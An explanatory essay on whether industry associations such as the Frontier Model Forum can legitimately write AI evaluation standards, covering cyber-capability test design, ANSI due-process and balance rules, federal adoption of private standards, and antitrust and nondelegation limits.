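# Industry Associations as Writers of AI Evaluation Standards: Legitimacy and Antitrust Limits

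## AI evaluation standards and the bodies that write them

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and governments and a small industry of outside testers also run their own. An evaluation standard is a written, agreed method for running one of these tests or reporting the result, sometimes with a pass mark. Most methods in use today are still the working practices of a single laboratory or institute rather than agreed standards, so two results for the same model can be hard to compare.

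Older industries have mostly written their testing standards privately. Committees of manufacturers, insurers, engineers and officials agree on how to test a boiler or an electric cable, and governments often write the committee's document into law instead of drafting their own. Much of this work happens inside industry associations, which the companies in an industry fund and mostly govern. AI companies have had one since 2023, the Frontier Model Forum, and in September 2026 press reports described a plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for another, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Governments now have to decide how much weight to give the standards such bodies write.

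### What an evaluation standard has to fix

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests whether advanced models can help with cyberattacks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with no human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. These results depend on half a dozen choices that somebody had to make, as well as on the models themselves.

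An evaluation standard first needs to specify the task. The AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks through which a model must carry an attack from first access to the end. One of these, Zero Energy, had no deliberately planted way in. Irregular, a private testing company, used its FrontierCyber suite, which has models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63% on the Easy challenges and 39% on the Hard ones, with no Elite challenge solved. The two results are compatible because the tests measure different skills, but a company free to pick its own task could truthfully publish either "succeeded every time", based on Zero Energy, or "solved nothing at the top level", based on FrontierCyber.

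The access given to a model during testing matters as much. The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, which shows their underlying capability. A test with the safeguards on would show what someone using the public version could get the model to do, which is also reasonable to measure. Access also includes the model's starting position and the opposition it faces. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

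Then there is effort. Evaluators speak of "elicitation", the work of drawing out abilities that a model has but does not show under default settings. Ten members, among them the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, belong to a network of government evaluators, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that poor elicitation can badly misestimate what a model can do. Time and computing budgets count as effort as well. According to Thesis9, GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. A protocol with a five-hour limit would have recorded twelve failures out of twelve. The institute's trend figures carry the same kind of condition: Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes its February 2026 estimate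 that the length of cyber task models can complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, "given a 2.5M token limit". (Tokens are the chunks of text a model reads and writes.)

The meaning of an evaluation result depends on how it is scored. Irregular reports an average success rate of 59% for one of its suites, but for another it reports that the model solved 20 of 22 challenges "at least once". The average is a better measure of reliability, while the count of challenges solved at least once is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying. When a second AI model does the grading, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises checking a sample of its grades against human judgement. The Network also advises scoring every model the same way, but allows prompts to differ when the aim is to find each model's best performance.

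Developers are least sure about thresholds, which determine what happens when a model reaches a given score. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum has published a framework, a company policy for managing severe risks, that covers advanced cyber threats. Yet the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) concedes that setting and evaluating the thresholds can be challenging. Part of the difficulty is choosing whether to measure a model's risk against a fixed baseline or against whatever is already on the market. The Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) leaves that choice open. It observes that a fixed baseline is consistent but "could handicap development if other actors proceed with less stringent safeguards". A moving baseline invites "risk creep", in which each new model adds only a little risk to the last but the total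 keeps rising.

The final step is the report. The score means very little unless the reader knows all of the above. The institute stated that its results do not reflect performance with safeguards engaged. The government evaluators' guide goes further and advises testers who change a protocol during testing to document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

### Four jobs that are easy to run together

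AI evaluation involves four separate jobs: writing the standard, running the test, certifying that the tester is competent and independent, and deciding what follows from the result, such as release, delay, a fine or a government contract. Arguments about "industry self-regulation" often fail to distinguish these jobs, partly because one organisation often does several of them.

A chemistry test from October 2026 shows how a company and a government can divide the work of AI evaluation. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions that measure how much a model helps with chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale AI, a company that sells testing services, wrote the test and ran about 30 models through it. Its partner was the AI centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the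 US government's measurement agency. The government side chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions.

Certification is the least developed of the four. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims still rely entirely on tests that companies produce or vendors they select, and proposes a new body to accredit and fund testers. "Entirely" seems too strong, because the British and American governments test some models themselves, but the claim fairly describes the private market, where companies usually choose their own testers.

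Governments also blur these roles. In August 2026 the White House said it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but it disclosed neither the document nor the metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Officials may have good security reasons for withholding them, but outsiders cannot tell what passing would mean.

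### Who writes the methods now

The Frontier Model Forum is the clearest case of an industry association. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. It is a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for business leagues. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, member firms fund it through fees and oversee it through an operating board of their representatives, and it does not lobby.

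The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* sets three conditions for joining: the resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, a record on safety, and a commitment to fund the Forum's safety work for at least three years. To meet the safety condition, a firm must show, for example, that its review process can delay or suspend a release. The first condition excludes customers, academics, independent testers and most smaller developers, since a "frontier" model must outperform every model that has been in wide use for a year or more. In the 2023 joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the founders promised that an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" would help guide strategy. An earlier version of the Forum's mission statement still referred to the board in the future tense, but the current version does not mention it.

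The Frontier Model Forum has published guidance with no pass marks. Its publications range from a 2023 brief on red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) to five technical reports released between April 2025 and February 2026. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) is typical. It sensibly explains that a valid assessment needs proper elicitation, consistent protocols across models, suitable baselines and honest statistics.

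The guidance may matter more if other bodies adopt it. In September 2025 the Frontier Model Forum (2025) sent NIST comments on a planned testing standard. It asked for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose models, recommended that NIST draw on the Forum's own reports for it, and suggested feeding the result into the international standards system. Practices that began inside six companies could thus pass through the Forum's reports and NIST's guidance into a global standard. The Forum also urged NIST to consider "marginal risk", the danger a model adds beyond what other tools already pose. There is a good argument for this, since a model that repeats a library book adds little danger. But marginal risk also closely resembles the moving baseline whose "risk creep" the Forum had described three months earlier.

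MLCommons has a broader membership than the Forum. It is a non-profit consortium of chip makers, cloud companies, AI developers and academics, best known for MLPerf, a set of tests that compare the speed of AI hardware. Members pay dues, and working groups write the tests. In December 2024 it released AILuminate, which grades a chatbot's responses to hazardous prompts in twelve categories. MLCommons therefore writes tests and issues grades, which the Forum has so far not done, but its members include companies whose products it grades.

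The international committee for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a subcommittee that the two main global standards organisations run together. Each national standards body has one vote, and companies take part through the experts they send to national delegations. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which also sets the procedural rules for accredited American standards developers, holds the US seat. SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 of 2023, specifies how an organisation should manage its AI work but contains no method for testing whether a model can break into a network.

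Taxpayers fund NIST, and its staff make decisions after collecting comments, without a vote. Since March 2025 it has been trying out "zero drafts", thorough first versions of a standard that it writes with public input and then proposes to a private standards developer, which may change the text or decline to take it up. The pilot covers two topics, documentation and testing. NIST released a full public draft on documentation in July 2026, but the testing draft was still an outline at the end of that month. Its stated scope is a general framework that doesn't focus on specific methods, so it would leave most of the choices in the cyberattack example to someone else.

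NIST's AI centre does more detailed work. It began as the AI Safety Institute, was long known as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in autumn 2026 became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name followed a September executive order that, according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, directed federal agencies to replace "AI" with "superintelligence". In January 2026 the centre released *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft voluntary guidance on automated tests. In November it released *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on measuring "uplift", the help a model gives a person beyond what that person could already do. That draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

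CAISI also runs tests. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports agreements to examine models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. But NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among the centre's duties serving as industry's main point of contact in government and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", so the centre is not a neutral evaluator.

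### Why a regulator would want the industry's help, and why it would hesitate

One argument for involving AI companies in writing evaluation standards is their expertise. In its comments to NIST, the Frontier Model Forum contrasted a general-purpose model with a program that looks for pneumonia in X-rays. The X-ray program has narrow inputs and well-understood risks, so its test is fairly straightforward to write. Nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose model might do, and many of the people who can make the best guesses work for the developers. Another argument is access, since an outside tester normally needs the developer's cooperation to study a closed model with its safeguards off.

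Speed is the most pressing reason for industry bodies to write evaluation standards. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported the first model to complete its simulation of a small, weakly defended network. By December two models had beaten the hardest range it had built. NIST needed sixteen months to bring one zero draft to public comment. It is less clear whether an industry body would produce a real standard faster. The Forum's reports came quickly, but members can agree much more easily on a report that describes what they already do than on a pass mark that one of them might miss.

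But the companies that write the standard also sell what it tests. Commercial interests can influence every choice in the cyberattack example, even without bad faith. A team eager to ship may stop eliciting a little early or find a shorter time limit reasonable, which produces a lower, more reassuring score. Commercial interests can also favor more demanding tests, because large companies can accept a test that is too expensive for a small rival.

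Models can learn the answers to public tests, and Fenkell, quoted in FedScoop, says test data needs to be held back. Outside inspection is the usual protection against a self-serving standard, and secrecy makes it harder. A body can publish its method and keep the questions private, but then someone other than the companies has to be able to check the questions.

A government considering such a standard therefore needs to know whether it should rely on the standard, which depends on whether the test measures the danger in question and whether people who don't sell models had a real say in the method and the pass mark. It also needs to know whether the companies acted lawfully in making the standard, because agreements among competitors on the conditions for releasing their products receive close antitrust scrutiny. A standard can satisfy one of these requirements and fail the other. Six companies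 might write an excellent cyber test and, at the same meeting, agree to keep a rival's model off the market, and the quality of the test would not by itself excuse the agreement. A committee might also follow every antitrust rule and still produce a test so easy that every model passes.

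## What ANSI's due-process rules require

The United States already has rules for giving outsiders a say in privately written standards. ANSI accredits the organisations that write standards but writes none itself, and it lets a document be called an "American National Standard" only if the developer followed ANSI's procedures. ANSI (2025) issued the current edition of those procedures, the *Essential Requirements*, in January 2025. Just over a year later, ANSI (2026) confirmed in a notice to developers that this edition remains in effect unchanged.

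ANSI's rules rest on a right to due process, which lets any person, company or agency with a direct and material interest in a standard state a position and the reasons for it, have that position considered, and appeal. An association can publish a testing method without ANSI, as the Frontier Model Forum does with its reports. But it then can't call the method an American National Standard, and has a harder time claiming that it is the kind of standard that OMB Circular A-119 tells federal agencies to prefer.

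### From accreditation to audit

An association that wanted to turn a cyberattack test like the AI Security Institute's into an American National Standard would first apply to ANSI's Executive Standards Council for accreditation. The applicant must be a legal entity with written procedures that satisfy the *Essential Requirements*. ANSI announces the application in its bulletin, *Standards Action*, and the council considers public comments before it decides. The council examines procedures rather than technical skill or funding, so an industry association can qualify. A public body can also run the process. NIST's *Procedures for the Development of American National Standards* (2025) describes how its Information Technology Laboratory does so by canvass, polling interested parties instead of convening a committee.

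An AI association would find the openness rule harder to meet. Participation has to be open to everyone directly and materially interested, with "no undue financial barriers". The developer can't make a vote on the consensus body conditional on membership in any organisation, or unreasonably restrict votes by technical qualification. The Frontier Model Forum could sponsor a standard without changing its own membership conditions, but it would have to let non-members vote on the text.

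ANSI publishes a notice at the start of a project, and anyone may comment for 30 days. If a commenter claims in writing that the project duplicates or conflicts with another existing or proposed American National Standard, a meeting must be held within 90 days of the comment deadline. The outcome isn't binding unless the developer agrees, so a rival can use this process to delay a project but not to stop it.

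The developer also forms the consensus body, the group whose votes approve the standard. Any interested party may ask for the affiliation and interest category of each member. The draft is then open to public comment for at least 30, 45 or 60 days, depending on how easily the public can get the text. An interested party in any World Trade Organization member country can ask for the full 60 days, with exceptions for safety, health and environmental issues. The comment and voting periods may overlap.

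The developer must try to resolve any objection that comes with relevant comments and tell the objector in writing what it decided and why. Unresolved objections go to the whole consensus body, whose members may then change their votes. Any substantive change to the draft goes out for comment again.

ANSI defines consensus as substantial agreement among the directly and materially interested parties, meaning more than a simple majority but not necessarily unanimity. In ANSI's example of a voting rule, a majority of the consensus body must return ballots, including abstentions, and at least two-thirds of those voting yes or no must approve. A developer may propose another method.

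Anyone who has been or will be harmed by a procedural failure can appeal, normally to the standards developer first and then to ANSI. The developer must hear an appeal arguing that the committee never properly considered an objection to the time limit in a cyber test, but it need not hear one arguing that the limit is too short. The appellant has to prove the harm. Any fee the developer charges must be fixed and reasonable, and the developer must provide a way to request a waiver.

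ANSI's Board of Standards Review then decides whether to approve the standard. StandardsPortal's *Standards System FAQ* explains that ANSI evaluates how the developer made the standard, not the standard itself, so nobody at ANSI would run the cyber test or ask whether five hours is long enough. The board has some room to judge content, because it must refuse a standard that is contrary to the public interest, contains unfair provisions or is unsuitable for national use. But it may approve a standard administratively if no unresolved objections are on record. A test so easy that every model passes could therefore be approved if the labs liked it and no one else knew enough to object.

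Some developers with what ANSI calls an "extraordinary record" designate their own standards without the board's approval, in return for additional audits. A new AI body would be very unlikely to qualify at first.

Under ordinary maintenance, a developer must revise or reaffirm a standard within five years of its approval. ANSI can grant extensions, but approval lapses after ten years. Each year developers submit a form certifying their own compliance. ANSI audits a new developer shortly after approving its first standards, and usually every five years after that. It can order changes to procedures, send a standard back to the board, or suspend and later withdraw accreditation. ANSI keeps the audit reports confidential, but a developer may show its own report to anyone, so a government considering whether to rely on a standard could ask the developer for it.

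### Balance and dominance

Balance concerns who holds the votes. The developer sorts voters into interest categories and must consider at least three: producer, user and general interest. No category should hold more than one-third of the seats for safety-related standards, or a majority for other standards.

ANSI calls these the "historical" criteria, and they are not absolute. A developer can ask ANSI to approve a different formula. Without that approval, a developer whose consensus body doesn't meet the criteria must reach out to the missing groups, but the rule doesn't require it to stop work. Baron, Contreras and Larouche (2021), in *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations*, contrast this with ASTM International, a large American developer whose rules keep a draft off the ballot until users, consumers and general-interest voters together equal or outnumber the producers.

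ANSI defines dominance as "dominant authority, leadership, or influence by reason of superior leverage, strength, or representation", to the point where other viewpoints don't get fair consideration. Under its 2016 guidance, which Baron and colleagues quote, achieving balance and avoiding dominance are separate requirements, since one interest can dominate a balanced body and a slightly unbalanced body may be free of dominance. ANSI requires a test for dominance only when an interested party alleges it in writing.

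AI labs would have leverage beyond their share of the votes. Suppose they held a third of the votes but also supplied the only access to unreleased models, the computing power for trial runs and the staff who wrote the first drafts. The other members would be voting on numbers they couldn't reproduce. That could well meet ANSI's definition of dominance, but somebody would have to complain, and the people best placed to notice are outside testers who need the labs' cooperation for their next project.

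Drafting groups are another way around quotas on voting seats. Contreras (2019), in *Understanding "Balance" Requirements for Standards-Development Organizations*, recalls that the law professor Robert Hamilton saw this at ASTM in the 1970s. The formal voting committees kept to their quotas, but smaller working groups, drawn largely from industry, did much of the detailed work. In AI evaluation, a similar group would probably settle the token budget and the scoring rule long before the balanced voting committee saw them.

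### A vote of twenty-one

Suppose a consensus body of 21 members, seven from AI labs, votes on a cyber test with a pass mark. Such a test is safety-related on any ordinary reading, so the one-third criterion applies. Seven is exactly one-third of 21, so the body is balanced with respect to the labs. The table applies ANSI's model voting rule.

| The seven labs | The other fourteen | Share in favour | Result |
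|---|---|---|---|
| 7 no | 14 yes | 14 of 21 (66.7%) | Passes |
| 7 no | 13 yes, 1 abstains | 13 of 20 (65.0%) | Fails |
| 7 no | 13 yes, 1 no | 13 of 21 (61.9%) | Fails |
| 6 no, 1 abstains | 12 yes, 2 abstain | 12 of 18 (66.7%) | Passes |
| 7 yes | 3 no, 1 abstains, 10 return no ballot | 7 of 10 (70.0%) | Passes |

If all seven labs vote no, the standard passes only if all 14 other members vote yes. A single abstention defeats it, because the rule leaves abstentions out of the count and only 13 of the remaining 20 votes are yes. A minority can therefore meet the balance criterion and still be only one vote short of a veto, and 14 people from universities, agencies, insurers and software companies will seldom all agree.

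The labs could use this position to influence a standard without defeating it. The standards developer has to try to resolve their objections, so they could offer to change their votes in return for, say, a shorter time limit on a test. This is not improper, since the rules exist partly to produce compromise, but a shorter time limit can turn a failing score into a passing one.

At least when everybody votes, passing a standard is harder for the labs than blocking one, because they would need seven allies. Low turnout helps them. In the last row, 11 returned ballots satisfy the model rule, and seven lab votes would be enough to pass a standard over three objections. The three objectors would still be entitled to written answers, and the Board of Standards Review would have to consider their unresolved objections.

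The labs' voting power depends heavily on how the developer classifies the document. If the developer decided that it was not safety-related, the labs could hold ten of the 21 seats. If all ten voted no, the other members would have only 52% of the vote, far short of two-thirds. To pass a text of their own, the labs would need only four allies. A template for reporting test results might be classified as not safety-related, even if regulators later used the reports to decide on releases.

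All of this assumes that the labs vote together. They are competitors, and a lab whose model already passes a strict test may want the test to stay strict.

### Where the balance rules came from

According to Baron and colleagues, the idea of balance goes back to the International Association for Testing Materials, which in 1898 wanted its technical committees split nearly equally between producers and consumers. "Consumers" meant industrial buyers, such as the railways that bought steel. Each side could protect its own interests because it had engineers and money, and because a standard it rejected would have gone unused.

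The one-third criterion was a response to consumer advocates such as Ralph Nader, who argued in the 1960s and 1970s that large companies wrote standards to shut out competitors and pass off hazardous products as safe. In 1974 ANSI adopted the one-third limit for safety committees and had a board check their membership. In 1983, as the federal government deregulated, ANSI dropped the routine check and relabelled the limits "historical". A 1987 revision brought back the word "balance" but not the check. ANSI therefore enforced the limit as a rule for about nine years, though it now reads like a firm cap.

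Practice elsewhere is just as uneven. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's basic protocols, has no formal balance requirement and has chosen not to seek ANSI accreditation. It argues that letting anyone take part achieves the same result. The International Organization for Standardization told its national members in 2019 not to use quotas, though it still wants them to aim for balance. Baron and colleagues conclude that balance has no generally accepted definition and that its implementation varies, "sometimes dramatically", between developers.

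Contreras isn't neutral on quotas, since he was the Task Force's lawyer and co-signed its 2012 letter defending its approach. But Federal Trade Commission staff had similar doubts by 1983. They found that developers seldom applied quotas to working groups and often put people in the wrong category.

Baron and colleagues still see a use for a balanced committee, because a company that wants its own technical solution in the standard has to persuade people who have no stake in that solution. This would matter among AI labs too, since a lab might favour a test that suits its own models.

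### Filling the seats on an AI committee

The "user" of an AI evaluation standard is hard to identify. ANSI's user category has covered consumers, industrial buyers, government and labour. A software company that builds its product on a lab's model formally counts as a user, but it may want new models released as quickly as the lab does. With a cyber test, the people most exposed may never use the model, since a hospital can suffer an attack without buying any AI. ANSI lets standards developers add categories, and its suggestions include the directly affected public, insurers and regulatory agencies. For a test of dangerous capabilities, a standards developer would do well to use all three.

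A standards developer can also hide an imbalance by creating new categories. It could put seven "closed-model labs" in one category and seven "open-model labs" in another, and meet the one-third criterion even though 14 of the 21 members are producers. ANSI forbids creating categories to avoid the balance requirements, but applying that rule requires judging the developer's motive.

Evaluators who depend on the labs for their income are harder to classify. ANSI lists testing laboratories as a possible separate category, and standards developers typically classify members by the interests of their employer or sponsor. A member who receives funding from the developer or from other entities must disclose it, and the developer then judges whether to change the member's classification. Suppose that four of the 21 voters work for evaluators whose main customers are the labs. The body is balanced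 if the developer counts them separately, but if it counts them with the labs, one interest holds 11 seats, a majority. Even one of the four voting no with the seven labs would be enough to block the cyber test.

An industry association's standards can also harm testers. Contreras describes a 2018 suit by NSS Labs, which tested cybersecurity products, against the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization and several of its members. NSS alleged that the members had colluded on standards that disadvantaged some testers, and then refused to deal with testers who didn't comply. According to NSS, the organisation consisted mainly of security companies, with only a few testers. The Justice Department told the court that the organisation might lack the balance that a 2004 statute requires of standards developers seeking its antitrust protection. NSS's claims were allegations, but AI labs writing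 rules for the companies that test their models would be in much the same position as the security companies.

Seats for the public are the hardest to fill. Baron and colleagues report that few qualified people volunteer to represent consumers, workers or the environment. Those who do must find the time and money, and professional standards writers may ignore them. Companies sometimes take these seats instead. The retailer Sears, Roebuck, for example, once sat on ANSI's Consumer Council. ANSI training slides (2024) suggest that standards developers should waive membership fees for consumers and advance their expenses instead of reimbursing them later. Baron and colleagues find that the European Commission and some developers already pay for public representatives to take part, but that this has had little effect in most areas of standards work.

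AI has the advantage that universities and government institutes already test models, so qualified outsiders exist. These institutions may not be able to spare people for months of committee work, while a large lab can assign someone full time.

### New models and secret questions

The notice and comment periods alone take two to three months if they run one after the other. Drafting, written answers and appeals add more time. A claim of conflict can add another three months, and each substantive change needs a further round of comment. These delays are tolerable for boiler standards, but a cyber test for AI models can go out of date in less than a year.

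A developer can use ANSI's fast track, the provisional standard, but must publicly describe the circumstances that call for it. The consensus body can vote in as little as two weeks, and two-thirds of those voting must approve. The developer must start the full process within 45 days, and the provisional text expires after two years at most. The fast track saves time by dropping protections, so the developer need not try to resolve comments or hear an appeal before issuing the text. Outsiders would lose the right to a written answer to their comments, while an AI lab with a seat on the consensus body would still have its vote.

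Continuous maintenance looks like a better fit. The developer accepts proposals to change any part of the standard and acts on them according to a documented schedule, without a new project notice each time. But ANSI treats any revision of a requirement as substantive, so if the standard fixed a budget of 2.5 million tokens, raising it would take a new comment period and a new vote. The developer also couldn't move the number to an appendix that nobody voted on, because text from outside the consensus process can't contain anything needed for conformance. The developer might do better to standardise a rule for setting the number, such as requiring testers to raise the budget until the score stops improving. Such a rule would go out of date more slowly, though it could make some tests very expensive.

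ANSI's policy on commercial terms limits how a standard can use secret test questions. An American National Standard can't name the testing company that must be used, so labs couldn't write a favourite evaluator into one, though it may require independent testing in general for health, safety or environmental reasons. It also can't require a proprietary product. That rules out requiring one company's private question bank, which nobody else can obtain or recreate without the owner's consent. The standard could specify how to build such a bank, how hard the questions should be and how often to replace them. Two testers who followed those instructions would still have different questions, and might give the same model different scores.

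## How governments adopt private standards, and on what conditions

ANSI's approval gives a standard no legal force, so a company can lawfully ignore an American National Standard until a legislature, an agency or a court attaches some consequence to ignoring it. Governments can attach consequences in several ways, and a standard that is good enough for one may be far too weak for another.

### Five degrees of reliance

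The table ranks the main ways governments rely on private standards by legal force, from weakest to strongest. It uses a standard test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks as the example.

| Form of reliance | What happens to a lab that ignores the standard | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of good practice | Nothing directly, but a court may see it as a sign of carelessness | A jury hears that the lab skipped a test its competitors run |
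| Procurement condition | It loses the sale | An agency buys only models with a reported score |
| Safe harbour | It loses a protection from liability that other labs have | A state limits damages claims against labs that pass |
| Presumption of compliance | It has to prove in some other way that it meets the law | A statute demands adequate testing, and following the standard counts as adequate |
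| Binding rule | It breaks the law | A regulation forbids release without the test |

When a standard serves only as evidence, following it doesn't guarantee protection from liability. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to pick up weather warnings. Most tug operators didn't carry radios either, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to take a sensible precaution. An AI lab that ran the industry's usual test could be held liable in the same way.

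The ranking measures pressure on the lab, not protection for the people a model might harm. If a regulation requires labs to pass an easy test, a hospital hit by an AI-assisted attack can usually still sue and argue that a careful lab would have done more. If a safe harbour shields labs from liability for passing the same test, the hospital may have no claim left. A weak standard can therefore do more damage as a safe harbour than as a binding minimum, even though the binding rule has more legal force.

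### The federal preference for consensus standards

US agencies must by law consider private standards before writing their own. Section 12(d) of the *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* requires them to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies to carry out their policies. An agency can depart from this requirement if following it would be "inconsistent with applicable law or otherwise impractical", but the head of the agency must then send an explanation to the White House Office of Management and Budget. NIST summarizes these explanations each year, as in its *Twenty-Eighth Annual Report on Federal Agency Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (2025).

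OMB tells agencies how to apply the law in Circular A-119, which it last revised in January 2016. OMB (2016) defines a voluntary consensus body by five attributes:

- openness to interested parties, on a non-discriminatory basis
- balance, meaning "meaningful involvement from a broad range of parties", with no single interest dominating
- due process, including notice, time to review drafts and access to other participants' objections
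- an impartial appeals process for procedural complaints
- consensus, meaning general agreement but not necessarily unanimity

This resembles ANSI's list but is looser, since OMB sets no maximum share of seats for any group. The Essential Patent Blog reports that ANSI considered the draft revision slightly less inclusive than its own rules, so that a developer who met ANSI's rules would also meet OMB's. A developer can qualify without ANSI accreditation, because the agency that wants to use the standard can judge the process itself.

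An agency also has to decide whether the standard suits its purpose. OMB's factors include how well the standard protects public health and safety, whether small companies can comply with it, and whether fees or other barriers kept public interest groups out of the drafting. Agencies should also consider antitrust and conflict-of-interest laws. But the Circular is guidance for the executive branch, and an outsider who thinks an agency skipped these steps can't sue over the Circular alone.

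The 1995 Act lets agencies use private standards to meet their goals, but not to decide what those goals are. OMB likewise reserves to agencies the power to determine "the level of acceptable risk". For AI evaluation, this suggests having an industry body write the test method and a government agency set the pass mark.

It is harder than it looks for an agency to set the acceptable level of risk while leaving the test method to industry. OMB advises that methods of measurement or testing that are "primarily empirical" will ordinarily need less scrutiny than standards involving less objective factors. This makes sense for measuring the strength of steel. But in the AI Security Institute's cyber range, a five-hour limit would have turned twelve successes into failures. An agency that set a strict pass mark but accepted the industry's time limit without question would have let the industry decide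 most of the outcome. Agencies should probably treat time, token budgets and elicitation effort as part of the acceptable level of risk, and scrutinise them as closely.

### Standards made some other way

An industry association that doesn't meet the five attributes can still get its standard adopted. OMB prefers voluntary consensus standards to "government-unique" ones, which the government writes for its own use, but it doesn't forbid agencies from using other private standards. If a consensus standard exists but is impractical, OMB asks agencies to consider other standards that meet their needs and are widely used in the market before writing their own. If no suitable consensus standard exists, an agency may use another suitable standard, write one itself, or ask a standards developer to produce one.

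AI evaluation is mostly in the second position, because nobody has produced a consensus standard for testing a frontier model's ability to attack networks. A federal agency could therefore adopt a method from the Frontier Model Forum now, even though only member firms govern the Forum. The agency should still consider how far the Forum's process showed the five attributes, but it could adopt the method even if the process fell short on them.

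The reporting rules make this route even easier. Congress required agencies to explain themselves whenever they use standards from outside the consensus bodies in place of consensus ones, but OMB describes this more narrowly as a duty to report on government-unique standards. An agency that wrote its own cyber test when a consensus test existed would clearly have to explain its choice, while one that borrowed a test from a closed group of labs might read the Circular as requiring no report.

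Agencies can also improve a private standard before they adopt it. The 1995 Act requires them to take part in consensus bodies when this serves the public interest and fits their mission and budget. OMB encourages their staff to vote in those bodies and help govern them. NIST's AI centre could send testers to a committee so that at least some members can check the labs' figures.

### Putting a private document into a regulation

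An agency can make a standard binding by copying its text into a regulation, but it usually incorporates the document by reference instead. Under the Freedom of Information Act, the incorporated material counts as published in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, if it is "reasonably available" to the people it affects and the journal's director approves the reference. Under part 51 of title 1 of the *Code of Federal Regulations*, an agency proposing a rule must summarise the document and explain how readers can get it. Before issuing the final rule, the agency applies for the director's approval, and the final text must identify the exact edition by title, date and publisher.

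Approval covers only the edition cited in the rule. If the standards developer later publishes a better version, the old one remains the law until the agency amends its rule. Federal agencies generally have to give the public notice and a chance to comment before they change a binding requirement. A reference to "the latest edition" would skip that step and let a private committee change federal law by revising its own standard.

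OMB asks agencies to review incorporated standards every three to five years, or sooner if safety or changing technology calls for it. For an uncontroversial update, an agency can issue a "direct final rule", which skips the usual proposal stage. If it decides against the newest version of a standard, it should explain why.

A review every three years would be far too slow for a cyber test. At the pace the AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks a model can complete would grow about 200-fold in that time. An agency could put only the stable parts of the method in its regulation, such as the duty to test with safeguards off, and leave the numbers to guidance, which it can change quickly but can't enforce as law.

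### Who may read the standard

Standards developers hold copyright in their documents, and many fund their work partly by selling copies. When a standard becomes law, people may have to pay to read the rules that bind them. Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit that puts legal materials online, posted hundreds of such standards for anyone to read. ASTM and two other developers sued it in 2013.

In September 2023 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled that Public.Resource.Org made fair use of standards incorporated into law when it posted them free for non-commercial purposes. The group's purpose was to tell the public what the law is, which differed from the standards developers' purpose, and the developers hadn't shown much harm to their sales after years of free copying. The court didn't hold that standards lose their copyright when they become law, so a commercial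 publisher would have to argue that its own use was fair.

OMB is more cautious. It asks agencies to consider whether the developer will offer free read-only access during the comment period, what a copy costs, and whether there is a summary that non-specialists can understand. Falling short on any one of these isn't by itself a reason to reject a standard.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle than price for AI tests, because questions that nobody may read can't be "reasonably available". An agency could incorporate just the public method for building the questions, while a government laboratory held the questions themselves.

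### What a government can't hand over

Incorporating a dated edition raises few constitutional problems, because the agency itself chooses to adopt a text it can read in full. More arise when a private body's decisions bind people as soon as it makes them. The private nondelegation doctrine limits such arrangements.

The leading case is *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). Congress had let the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal, together with representatives of more than half the miners, fix maximum working hours for the whole industry. The Supreme Court struck this down as "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave power to private people whose interests might conflict with those of their competitors. A statute that let the three largest AI labs set binding release conditions for everyone else would look much the same.

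Congress then rewrote the coal law so that boards of producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or modify them. The Court upheld the new law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards worked under the commission's authority. Industry members could help set prices as long as a public body made the decision.

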